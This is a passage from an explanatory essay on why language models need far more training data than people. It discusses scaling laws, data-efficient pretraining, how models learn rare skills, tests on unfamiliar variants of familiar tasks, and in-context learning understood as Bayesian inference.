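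If prior knowledge matters this much, perhaps we should compare an educated adult with a trained model and count only the data each needs for the next task. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, a LessWrong reply to Patel, objects that his ratio is "measuring the wrong loop". It gives examples of trained models learning from little data: a frontier model will often learn a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. Gwern also thought that neural networks learn about as efficiently as people in narrow like-for-like comparisons, including learning from a prompt.

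Patel's point is about the expert data needed to add a skill to a model's weights, so these examples don't contradict it. But a person who works out a notation from one example can usually still read it a week later without the example, while a model with frozen weights needs to see the example again.

### Would a brain-sized model close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain may be larger than any of them. Patel compared the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, perhaps people need less data mostly because their brains are larger.

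The usual way to test this idea is with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from having finite data.

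The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given budget, the loss is lowest when a × (size penalty) = b × (data penalty), so the size penalty is b/a times the data penalty. Now let the model become infinitely large. The size penalty disappears, and to keep the loss the same, the data penalty can grow to 1 + b/a times what it was. The data can therefore shrink by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

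With the published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Patel rounded it to 10 and concluded that size can't explain a difference of thousands or millions of times.

The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the colors in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published values less accurate. Their exponents, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, reduce the factor to 7.1.

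Patel's factor applies only to a model that starts with the best balance of size and data, about 20 tokens per weight. Many models are far from that balance. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 2,000 tokens per weight because its developers wanted a small model that is cheap to run. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model could match Llama's predicted loss with about 1/170 of the text, compared with about 1/80 under the original constants. Increasing size therefore reduces the data needed by more than Patel's factor, at least for small models trained on a lot of text. But 1/170 of Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens is still about 90 billion, some 450 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

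A different formula might give a different answer. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed that the Chinchilla law makes its largest errors when size and data are far out of balance, because it treats the two penalties as independent. They raised the sum of the penalties to a power k:

loss = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

This cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for the largest runs in their own collection, which they left out of the fitting. The argument from size still fails, because the power applies to both penalties together, so it cancels out of the calculation above and only the exponents matter. With the exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted to two full collections of training runs, the reduction is about 7.7 for one and 2.7 for the other.

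Applying any of these formulas to a brain is still doubtful. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms their advice on dividing a budget between size and data, but that is little evidence about what happens far outside this range. The formula fitted badly for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and Besiroglu and colleagues left those runs out. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million words has one word for every 500,000 synapses, a ratio about 200,000 times lower than 0.4.

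We also don't know how many weights are equivalent to one synapse. A more basic problem is that the formula predicts loss on text, and people aren't especially good at predicting text. Gwern noted that even GPT-2 appears to do it better than they do. Taken literally, the corrected formula predicts that a network with 100 trillion weights, trained on 200 million tokens, would predict text about as well as one with 54 million weights trained on 1.4 billion tokens. This predicted loss doesn't measure what makes an adult competent.

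Patel's calculation is a good argument against expecting size alone to close the gap under current training methods. It doesn't show that people learn by a wholly different principle, because its constants depend on the training method as well as the type of network.

### Training on what a child gets

Researchers can also make the comparison by training models on roughly as much language as a child gets, as in the BabyLM competition. Some entrants tried presenting easier material first, as a parent or school might. According to the LessWrong post, this brought little improvement, which counts against the idea that children learn quickly because adults choose their lessons well.

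Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, included what children see in the training data. Their main source was BabyView, which has 863 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by young children, with about 673 hours of speech. They also trained models on adult head-camera video, instructional videos, and photographs with written captions. All four collections had a similar order of magnitude of images and utterances. One model design learns to match images with text, and the other generates text about an image.

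The collections differed greatly in how closely the words fit the pictures. Lin and colleagues measured this with an existing image-and-text model, checking how well its scores separated real pairs from randomly shuffled ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the captioned photographs scored 0.916, the instructional videos 0.193, and the baby videos 0.012, since parents seldom describe what a child is seeing.

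The test had more than 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar, using only words from each model's training data. Both designs scored near chance after training on natural head-camera video. With captioned photographs, they approached CLIP, a standard model trained on a vast number of web images. The amount of data was similar in both cases, so the main obstacle was the loose connection between words and images in the video. Because two quite different designs failed in the same way, it is hard to blame next-token prediction in particular.

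An earlier, more encouraging result came in 2024, when Vong and colleagues trained an image-matching model on 61 hours of video from a single child. The model learned to connect some words with objects, though researchers have questioned how robust and general that learning was. Neither experiment gave a model everything a child gets. Even 863 hours is about a tenth of a two-year-old's waking life, and it comes from many children. A recording also leaves out touch and the chance to point at something and get an answer. Lin and colleagues have set up a public challenge on this problem in which entrants may train only on the BabyView recordings, so any improvement will have to come from better methods.

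### Getting more from the same text

Developers have had little reason to use text sparingly while there was plenty of it, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples each year.

The simplest way to get more out of limited text is to train on it more than once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, summarize a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text, and that the benefit of more passes falls rapidly after about 40. Kim and colleagues found that with too many passes a model starts to overfit, which means it fits the details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

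Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could train a model on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, the same number Patel estimates for a human childhood. The lowest loss they reached with standard methods was 3.75. Making the model larger soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla law can't produce that result, because in its formula adding weights never raises the loss.

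The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the weights towards zero to reduce overfitting. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further, towards an estimated limit of 3.17 as both the size and the number of models go to infinity. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss.

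That figure is an extrapolation from several fitted curves. The best combination that was trained, five models of 1.4 billion weights each, improved results as much as training on 3.75 times as much data would. A smaller final model can keep much of the benefit. One 300-million-weight model, trained on the original text and on text generated by eight models of the same size, kept 83% of the improvement from combining those eight.

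Kim and colleagues reported a larger data saving, 17.5-fold, from continuing to train an existing model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and combined averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the 73-billion-token run used another group's settings, which Kim and colleagues had already found to be poor for small amounts of data. Smaller training batches and repeated passes alone raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. Part of the saving therefore comes from better tuning, but it is hard to tell how much.

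Standard pretraining treats a research paper and the computer code that implements it as separate documents, so it misses information about how they relate. To use that information, Yang and colleagues find pairs of similar documents, train a model to write the second when given the first, and use that model to generate new documents from the whole collection. They then train a new model on the real and generated text together.

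They tested this with 3-billion-weight models, using 10 billion different tokens in a 200-billion-token run and 50 billion in a one-trillion-token run. One comparison model was trained on the original text repeated 20 times, and another could use up to 20 times as much different text. The new method consistently beat repetition. According to the LessWrong post, it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that the additional real text produced. The first few doublings of a collection usually help more than later ones, so this result doesn't make the method equivalent to having 12 times as much data.

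The most unusual of these methods starts with data that contain no language. The LessWrong post describes 2026 work in which Lee and colleagues first trained a network on cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly change state according to a rule about their neighbors. Every sequence used a different, randomly chosen rule, so the network had to work out the rule from the earlier steps and apply it to predict what came next. This stage used about 160 million tokens and was followed by normal training on web text, mathematics or code. It cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, by up to about 6%. The models also reached a given perplexity roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than models trained from scratch.

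Starting with the grids worked better than starting with ordinary web text, even when the web text was ten times as long. Most of the benefit disappeared when Lee and colleagues reset the network's attention layers, which let it use earlier tokens when predicting later ones. Since the grids contain no facts or vocabulary, the network probably carried over to language a general ability to find a pattern in earlier tokens and continue it. It learned this through next-token prediction, from less text than a person encounters in childhood, but the saving in later training was tiny compared with a gap of 75,000.

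## Do models do worse on what they have seldom seen?

Even a collection of ten trillion tokens can contain very little about a particular subject. If models get their skills mainly through exposure, they should do well at tasks that are common in their training text and badly at rare ones, even when the rare ones are no harder. Some researchers have tested this by planting an invented task in the training text of small models. Others have given finished models a familiar task and an unusual version of it.

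### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a simple account of how exposure turns into skill. They supposed that what a model learns from text divides into separate pieces, each a fact or a small procedure, which the model either has or lacks. Some pieces help with prediction more often than others, and training acquires the most useful ones first. They also assumed that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th piece helps on a share of the text proportional to

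1 / k^(α + 1)

where α is a positive constant. If every piece lowers the loss equally wherever it applies, a model with the first n pieces has a loss that exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to 1/n^α. The smooth curves of scaling laws could then be averages over a great many sudden gains.

The amount of data matters because each piece needs a minimum number of examples. Suppose that minimum is 1,000 and the corpus has 10 trillion tokens.

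| The skill appears once per | Examples in the corpus | Text needed for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 10,000 | 1 trillion tokens |
| 10 billion tokens | 1,000 | 10 trillion tokens |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10 | 1,000 trillion tokens |

The model learns the most common of these skills from a tenth of the corpus. To learn the rarest, it would need either a corpus a hundred times as large or 990 more examples of that skill, which at 200 tokens each would total only 198,000 tokens. On this account, it makes sense for developers to buy examples from experts, as Patel says they do, because rare skills appear so seldom in general text.

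Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 from Pythia, a family of open language models. With that value, ten times as much data gives a model about 8.4 times as many skills, but its loss above the minimum falls by only 16% because the added skills are so seldom useful.

To check that the mechanism could work, they built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. A network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and a marker for the subtask, and had to predict whether three positions, different for each subtask, held an odd number of ones. With more data or more neurons, networks went quite suddenly from failing a subtask to solving it, while the average loss fell smoothly. They solved the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, with the most frequent first.

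The evidence from real text is weaker. On most tokens, Pythia's predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggested that most tokens draw on many skills, but they said their riskiest assumption was that everything models learn comes in separate pieces. Even a sudden jump in performance may follow a long period of hidden progress. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually built up useful internal features while still failing a task, then mastered it abruptly.

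The most important assumption for fast learning is that a model needs the same minimum number of examples for each new skill, however many it has already learned. This would mean that earlier skills don't make later ones easier to learn. The artificial problem couldn't test this, because knowing the three positions for one subtask doesn't help with the others. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that real skills may depend on one another.

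### Planting a rare skill in the training text

In ordinary text, a rare task may also be a hard one, which makes it difficult to tell why a model does badly on it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, avoided this problem by inventing tasks and controlling how often they appeared. They trained versions of the open language model OLMo, with between 4 million and 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with the invented tasks mixed in.

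Both tasks used 100 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. In one, the tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. In the other, they stood for numbers, and the model had to add two of them in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, and Huang and colleagues kept half out of training to see whether a model had learned the rule or only memorized answers. They compared runs that differed only in how often the task appeared, from about 1,000 questions per batch of text to one question every ten batches.

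Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were much rarer in the training data than smaller models needed, and they also answered questions left out of training. On modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when the task appeared more often. Grokking is a late shift in training from memorized answers to a general solution.

These are still large numbers of examples. One question every ten batches comes to 5,000 questions over a run of 50,000 batches. But any learner would need a lot of data for the comparison task. There are about 2^525 ways to order 100 tokens, and each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so even a perfect learner would need at least 525 comparisons to be certain of the whole order. The experiment shows how frequency affects training, but not how models compare with people.

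To explain the result, Huang and colleagues studied a simpler system in which 32 tasks share one layer of a network. The layer has room for a limited number of features, meaning patterns in the input that help to produce the answer. They proved that the network with the lowest loss keeps the features with the highest utility, where

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature matters to it

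Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's utility is its importance times its task's share of the data, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns only features for the common task, and it needs room for a fifth feature before it learns one for the rare task.

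When Huang and colleagues trained such networks, the losses matched this prediction, and training up to ten times longer didn't lower them. The wider networks learned a task that made up 0.25% of the data. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* repeats the 0.25% figure, which comes from these simplified networks, not the language models.

### Forgetting between examples

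A small network can begin to learn a rare task and then lose what it has learned. Huang and colleagues showed this by changing the gaps between rare examples while keeping their total number the same. They withheld the rare task for a while, then trained the networks on all the missed examples at once. Narrow networks improved each time but lost almost all of the improvement before they saw the task again. Wider networks kept some of it and continued to improve.

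The gaps between questions also affected the language models. They ended with a higher loss on the task when they saw 100 questions every 100 batches than when they saw one question in every batch, although the total number of questions was the same.

The changes each batch made to the weights help explain why. Huang and colleagues compared the direction of those changes with the direction that would most improve the planted task, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the model with 20 million weights, ordinary text alone averaged 0.10 but varied widely, so unrelated material kept disturbing the weights that the task needed. In the model with a billion weights, the average was almost exactly zero. Huang and colleagues concluded that once a large model has mostly learned the common material, that material stops producing strong updates, and rare skills have a chance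 to accumulate.

So part of what looks like slow learning in pretraining may be forgetting. This fits Sutton's complaint that training a network on something new often damages what it already learned, although the damage shrinks as models get larger. The number of exposures needed may not be fixed either, because the same 1,000 examples may be enough for one model and too few for another.

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that some models are too small to learn certain parts of their data, however long they train. The Chinchilla scaling law already implies something similar. With the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, a model less than about a seventh the size of one with the best balance of size and data could never match the larger model's loss, even with unlimited text. Huang and colleagues caution that such laws may not hold indefinitely and accept that other explanations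 of why size helps may also be right.

The largest language model in these experiments had 4 billion weights, less than a thousandth of Patel's guess for current frontier models, so we can't tell from them how rare a skill must be before a frontier model fails to learn it. The experiments do suggest that adding more examples of a skill to the data may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model.

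### How many exposures does a fact need?

Facts are easier to count than skills. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The models were based on the design of GPT-2 and had 1 million to 500 million weights. Each piece of information appeared 1,000 times in each model's training, so exposure stayed constant while model size and the number of facts varied.

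None of the models stored more than about 2.3 bits of information per weight, and those that had to store no more than 1.8 bits per weight learned nearly everything. A thousand exposures were therefore enough for almost perfect storage, as long as the model had room. Fewer might also be enough, but an experiment with a fixed number of exposures can't find the minimum. The invented biographies also lack most of the competing material in ordinary text, which Huang and colleagues found so disruptive for small models.

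The capacity figure may weaken the earlier argument that limited space pushes models towards general rules. At 1.8 bits per weight, that argument's 31-million-bit list of sums would fit in about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of a model with 8 billion. If the 1.8-bit figure holds for larger models and ordinary text, lack of space alone would hardly force such a model to learn addition instead of memorising the sums.

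### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar versions

In 2023, the leading commercial models did far worse on unusual versions of simple tasks than on common ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that use the same basic procedure but differ in how often they appear online. One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which internet forums often use to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift to use, gave an example, and had them decode the same 100 sentences at every shift.

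GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The other tasks showed similar gaps.

| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy on common version | Accuracy on rare version | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | 51% (shift of 13) | 2% (shift of 2) | Sentences to recover |
| Spell a word from a list of words | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) | Answers; vocabulary of the lists |
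| Apply a formula to a number | 33% (× 9/5, + 32) | 0% (× 7/5, + 31) | Starting numbers |
| Disguise a sentence | 39% (Pig Latin) | 13% (invented variant) | All rules except the added ending |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse) | Type of material |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues matched the two formulas' answers instead of their starting numbers, GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and still 0% on the other.

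GPT-4 had trouble sorting words into reverse alphabetical order. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order at similar rates. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, scoring 82% and 80%, so its trouble with reverse alphabetical order didn't come from a general difficulty with working backwards.

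McCoy and colleagues had to estimate the frequencies by counting examples in public collections of web text, because OpenAI had not published the training data. They also couldn't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift in their counts. The evidence is still hard to dismiss, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3.

GPT-4 also did worse when the answer was improbable. With the shift fixed at 13, its accuracy fell from 51% on natural sentences to 13% on improbable strings of words. Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so a decoder that followed the rule would have done equally well on both.

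Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, found the same pattern when they changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, where digits only go up to 8, so 27 + 46 is 74 instead of 73. They also asked about chess games in which knights and bishops had swapped starting places, and about a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

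They tested four models and used simpler questions to check that a model understood the new rule, such as what number comes next in a given base. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the original ones. All four models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are relatively common, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. In a task about guitar chords, GPT-4 likewise did best with the most common of the altered tunings.

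Wu and colleagues found that the models did better than chance on most altered tasks, and that models stronger on the familiar version were usually stronger on the altered one. These results suggest some shared ability, and the researchers didn't conclude that the models were only reciting. The altered tasks also weren't perfectly matched to the familiar ones in difficulty, since base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Later researchers have kept using this kind of test, and the dataset in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes arithmetic in the same four unusual bases.

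### A smaller gap in a reasoning model

A year later the gap had shrunk considerably. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to work through problems in many steps before answering.

On the original questions, o1-preview did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. It spelled words from the first letters of a list with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, compared with GPT-4's 3% on second letters. But when a model gets nearly everything right, you can't tell from its scores whether one version is harder for it, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks more difficult. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted substantially better in alphabetical order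 than in reverse. When the hidden messages were less probable, it decoded them better if their letters had been shifted by 13 places than by 12.

Accuracy on the cipher still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

The effect also appeared in the number of tokens o1-preview used. On ciphers and on spelling from lists, it used far more for the rare version, even where its accuracy was almost the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number for both versions. So for this model, rarity had mostly stopped causing errors on easy questions but sometimes still increased the number of tokens used. Later models might show no difference in accuracy on the original questions simply because they answer nearly all of them correctly, so a fair test would need harder questions or a count of the tokens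 used.

The comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about o1's training for anyone to separate the effects of reinforcement learning, different pretraining data and the extra steps the model takes before answering. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the remaining sensitivity came from next-token prediction, which was probably still a large part of o1's training.

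### Slower learning or no learning?

People also do better at what they have practised, so doing worse on rarely seen tasks doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. McCoy and colleagues cited psychology experiments going back to 1942 in which people did worse on a new task than on a similar one they had trained on. Dubey and colleagues found that video game players slowed down without familiar visual cues.

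The size of the effect might distinguish models from people. Few people who could decode ciphers that shift letters by 1 and 3 places would fail almost completely at a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues expected people to be less sensitive to such changes because they can apply one abstract procedure to every version. Wu and colleagues argued that people may do worse on altered tasks when they have little time but can often overcome this with more. Neither group tested people on its tasks, so these are expectations. If people do succeed by taking more time, o1-preview looks more like a person than GPT-4 did, because it used extra tokens on rare versions.

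A low score on a rare task can also have different causes. A model that has seen ten examples of a skill may need more, while a small model that forgets between examples may need them closer together. GPT-4 had trouble with ciphers for another reason, since its prompt included the rule. When McCoy and colleagues prompted it to work step by step, it decoded much better without further training, though it still did better on common shifts than rare ones. They claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that models can't do them.

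None of this evidence establishes the critics' claim that a model gains a new skill only when developers supply plenty of data for it, because even a very efficient learner would do better with more practice. The claim is true only if a model still needs many examples to learn the next skill, however much it has already learned. Michaud and colleagues assumed this instead of testing it. Huang and colleagues mixed their tasks into the training of new models, so they didn't measure how quickly an already capable model would learn those tasks.

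Wu and colleagues came closer to testing this by putting worked examples of addition into GPT-4's prompt. Accuracy in the unusual bases rose with up to 16 examples, without any change to the model's weights. The improvement slowed as the number of examples approached 16, and accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 remained well below accuracy in base 10.

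## Why does predicting text produce learning from examples in the prompt?

Wu and colleagues improved GPT-4's addition in unusual bases by putting worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI had reported similar improvements in 2020 with GPT-3, a base model that nobody had trained to learn from examples. Probability theory explains why training on prediction can still produce this ability, and which kinds of training text are needed.

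### What GPT-3 did with examples

In 2020, developers usually adapted a pretrained model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-3's 175 billion weights fixed and put examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. They compared this with giving the model one example or only an instruction.

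On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The examples can't have taught it the facts it needed, because they answered other questions. They may just have shown what an answer should look like.

Brown and colleagues also invented five puzzles in which the model had to restore a distorted word. These come closer to testing learning, because each has a procedure to pick up.

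| Distortion | Example | Instruction only | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Middle letters scrambled, two kept at each end | opoepnnt | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters cycled round | lyinevitab | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Middle letters scrambled, one kept at each end | criroptuon | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
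| Letters reversed | stcejbo | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Such artificial puzzles were unlikely to be in the training text, and GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples. Brown and colleagues concluded that it appeared to learn them from the prompt, though they couldn't rule out that the training text contained them. However, even a hundred examples did not help GPT-3 recover words spelled backwards. All five puzzles are awkward for a model that receives tokens instead of letters, since it has to work out which letters each token contains. For prompts in general, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task or recognizes one from training, a question that needs other experiments.

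Larger models gained more from examples. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on the same amount of data, 300 billion tokens each. Averaged across 42 tests, accuracy rose faster with model size when the prompt contained many examples than when it contained none. They described this average as a rough summary rather than a rigorous measure. On the inserted-symbols puzzle, accuracy also rose faster with the number of examples for larger models.

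GPT-3 learns quickly if we count only the examples in the prompt and not the 300 billion tokens used in pretraining. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model.

### Why the loss depends on how fast a model adapts

Without the division by the number of tokens, the training loss on a text is a sum:

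−log p(token 1) − log p(token 2 | token 1) − … − log p(token T | all earlier tokens) = −log p(whole text)

The two sides are equal because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Lowering the loss on a text therefore means raising the probability the model assigns to the whole text. Early tokens count as much as late ones, so every bad prediction the model makes before it has identified the kind of text adds to the loss.

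Suppose a technical manual uses an invented notation 20 times. A model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 before it learns the notation and 0.9 afterwards.

| Uses needed to pick up the notation | Total loss over the 20 uses |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 24.1 |
| Never picks it up | 46.1 |

The model that needs three uses to learn the notation gives the 20 tokens together a probability nearly five million times as high as the model that needs ten does. If the training text contains many manuals like this, each with its own notation, a model that learns notations quickly will have the lowest loss.

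This qualifies the first step of the critics' argument. The loss doesn't depend on how much data training took, but it is higher for a trained model that needs ten examples within a text to learn a pattern than for one that needs three. Next-token prediction therefore directly trains a model to learn quickly from the text in its context, even though it doesn't train the weights to learn quickly.

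Learning to expect names that have already appeared in a text lowers a model's average loss far more than learning about any one rare name, because it helps with every rare name in every novel. Suppose a surname makes up 20 of every million tokens in the whole training collection, but one in every 100 tokens of a 100,000-token novel about a family of that name. Knowledge of this surname alone has almost no effect on the average loss over the whole collection. But a model that raises the name's probability from 20 in a million to one in 100 in the opening pages lowers its average loss on the novel by about 0.05.

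### Learning to learn

Before GPT-3, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyzed why prediction favors fast adaptation in networks that predict simple sequences. It described this as meta-learning, or learning to learn. In the paper's procedure, a program picks a task at random and generates a sequence from it. A network starts with a blank memory and predicts each item from the ones before. The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss, and repeats the process with another task. The network never receives the name of the task, so it can only identify the task from the sequence.

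The predictor with the lowest expected loss is then

p(next item | items so far) = sum over tasks of [p(task | items so far) × p(next item | task, items so far)]

The predictor with the lowest expected loss averages the predictions that would be right for each task, giving more weight to tasks that fit the items so far and were common in training. Statisticians call this a Bayesian mixture. Its expected loss is lowest because the sequences come from this mixture of tasks, and the expected value of minus log p is lowest when p matches the true probabilities. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) applies this to prompts and concludes that no predictor that starts without knowing the task can adapt faster, on average over the training tasks.

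A coin makes this concrete. Suppose every training sequence came from one of two equally common coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.8. A fully trained network then receives ten flips of an unknown coin, six of them heads. The 0.8 coin produces that particular sequence with probability 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴, and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴. The first figure is 16 times the second, so the probability that this is the 0.8 coin is 16/17. The prediction for the next flip is

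(16/17 × 0.8) + (1/17 × 0.2) = 0.76

If the training coins instead had every possible bias in equal proportion, the best prediction would be (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which here is 7/12, or about 0.58.

| Flips so far | Prediction after training on two coins | Prediction after training on all biases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
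| 60 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The narrowly trained network settles on the right answer sooner if the unknown coin is the 0.8 coin. But if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, that network can never learn this, and more flips only push its prediction closer to 0.8. Both networks had the same objective and could have the same design, so the difference in what each could learn from a sequence, and how fast, came from the training data.

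Real networks can come close to these ideal predictions. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes, on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. When they mapped the states of its memory, they found nearly the same grid as in a program that counts heads and tails and applies the formula. The network needed a million flips of training to predict a new coin well after seeing ten flips. Ortega and colleagues described the result as a slow learning system that ends up carrying out a fast one, and noted that meta-learning can require a very large amount of training data.

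If this also describes language models, it would explain how a model whose weights change slowly during training can still pick up a notation from one example in its prompt.

### From coins to language

Language models train on text without task labels, but this text shares some structure with sequences of labelled tasks. A bilingual phrasebook, a table of football results and a court judgment each keep to one subject and format for pages. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this long-range coherence teaches a model to learn from prompts. To predict the later parts of a document well, a model has to infer the hidden concept that the parts share. Examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the same inference works on them.

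In a test of this idea, transformers and recurrent networks both learned from examples in the prompt after training on a small artificial language whose documents had hidden concepts of this kind. Like large language models, they were sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes performed worse with examples than without them. Larger models learned better from the prompt than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. So the loss alone doesn't determine how well a model learns from examples, even when the training data favor that ability.

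Ortega and colleagues also argued that meta-learning can arise when a network trains on one long stream, without anyone setting up separate tasks. A network with a finite number of memory states must eventually return to an earlier state. The stretches between returns then act like separate sequences, each with its own hidden task. But they noted that developers can't easily control what such a network learns to learn.

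The theory describes an ideal predictor. A real model may fall short of it because its network is too small, its training stops early, or gradient descent settles on something worse, which is close to Sutton's complaint. Genewein and colleagues accept these limits but expect models to come closer to the ideal as they improve.

One piece of evidence suggests that current models aren't strictly Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor's forecast shouldn't drift, on average, when it continues a sequence with its own guesses. With six heads in ten flips, the all-biases predictor gives heads 7/12. If it generates a head, the forecast rises to 8/13, and if it generates a tail, it falls to 7/13. Weighted by their probabilities, these average exactly 7/12. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert knowledge out of language models, describes a study from the same year that found large language models breaking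 this rule. That is a problem for the claim that models calculate exact Bayesian averages. It is less of a problem for the argument from the loss, which requires only that faster adaptation lowers the loss and that training moves models some way toward faster adaptation.

Even an ideal predictor can't learn everything from a prompt. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins of every bias, then looked for a short prompt that would make them behave as if they had trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. None of the prompts they found worked well enough, even those made of arbitrary numbers that no sequence of flips could produce, but several methods of changing the weights did. Flips fail because they can only concentrate the network's estimate around a single bias, not split it between 0.2 and 0.8 while ruling out everything in between. A prompt can therefore move a model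 to one task within the range it trained on, but some of the model's starting assumptions can change only through its weights.

### How a network carries it out

The argument so far covers what training favors, but not how a network with frozen weights could learn from examples in its prompt. Researchers have found one mechanism for this inside language models and have shown that transformers can carry out another.

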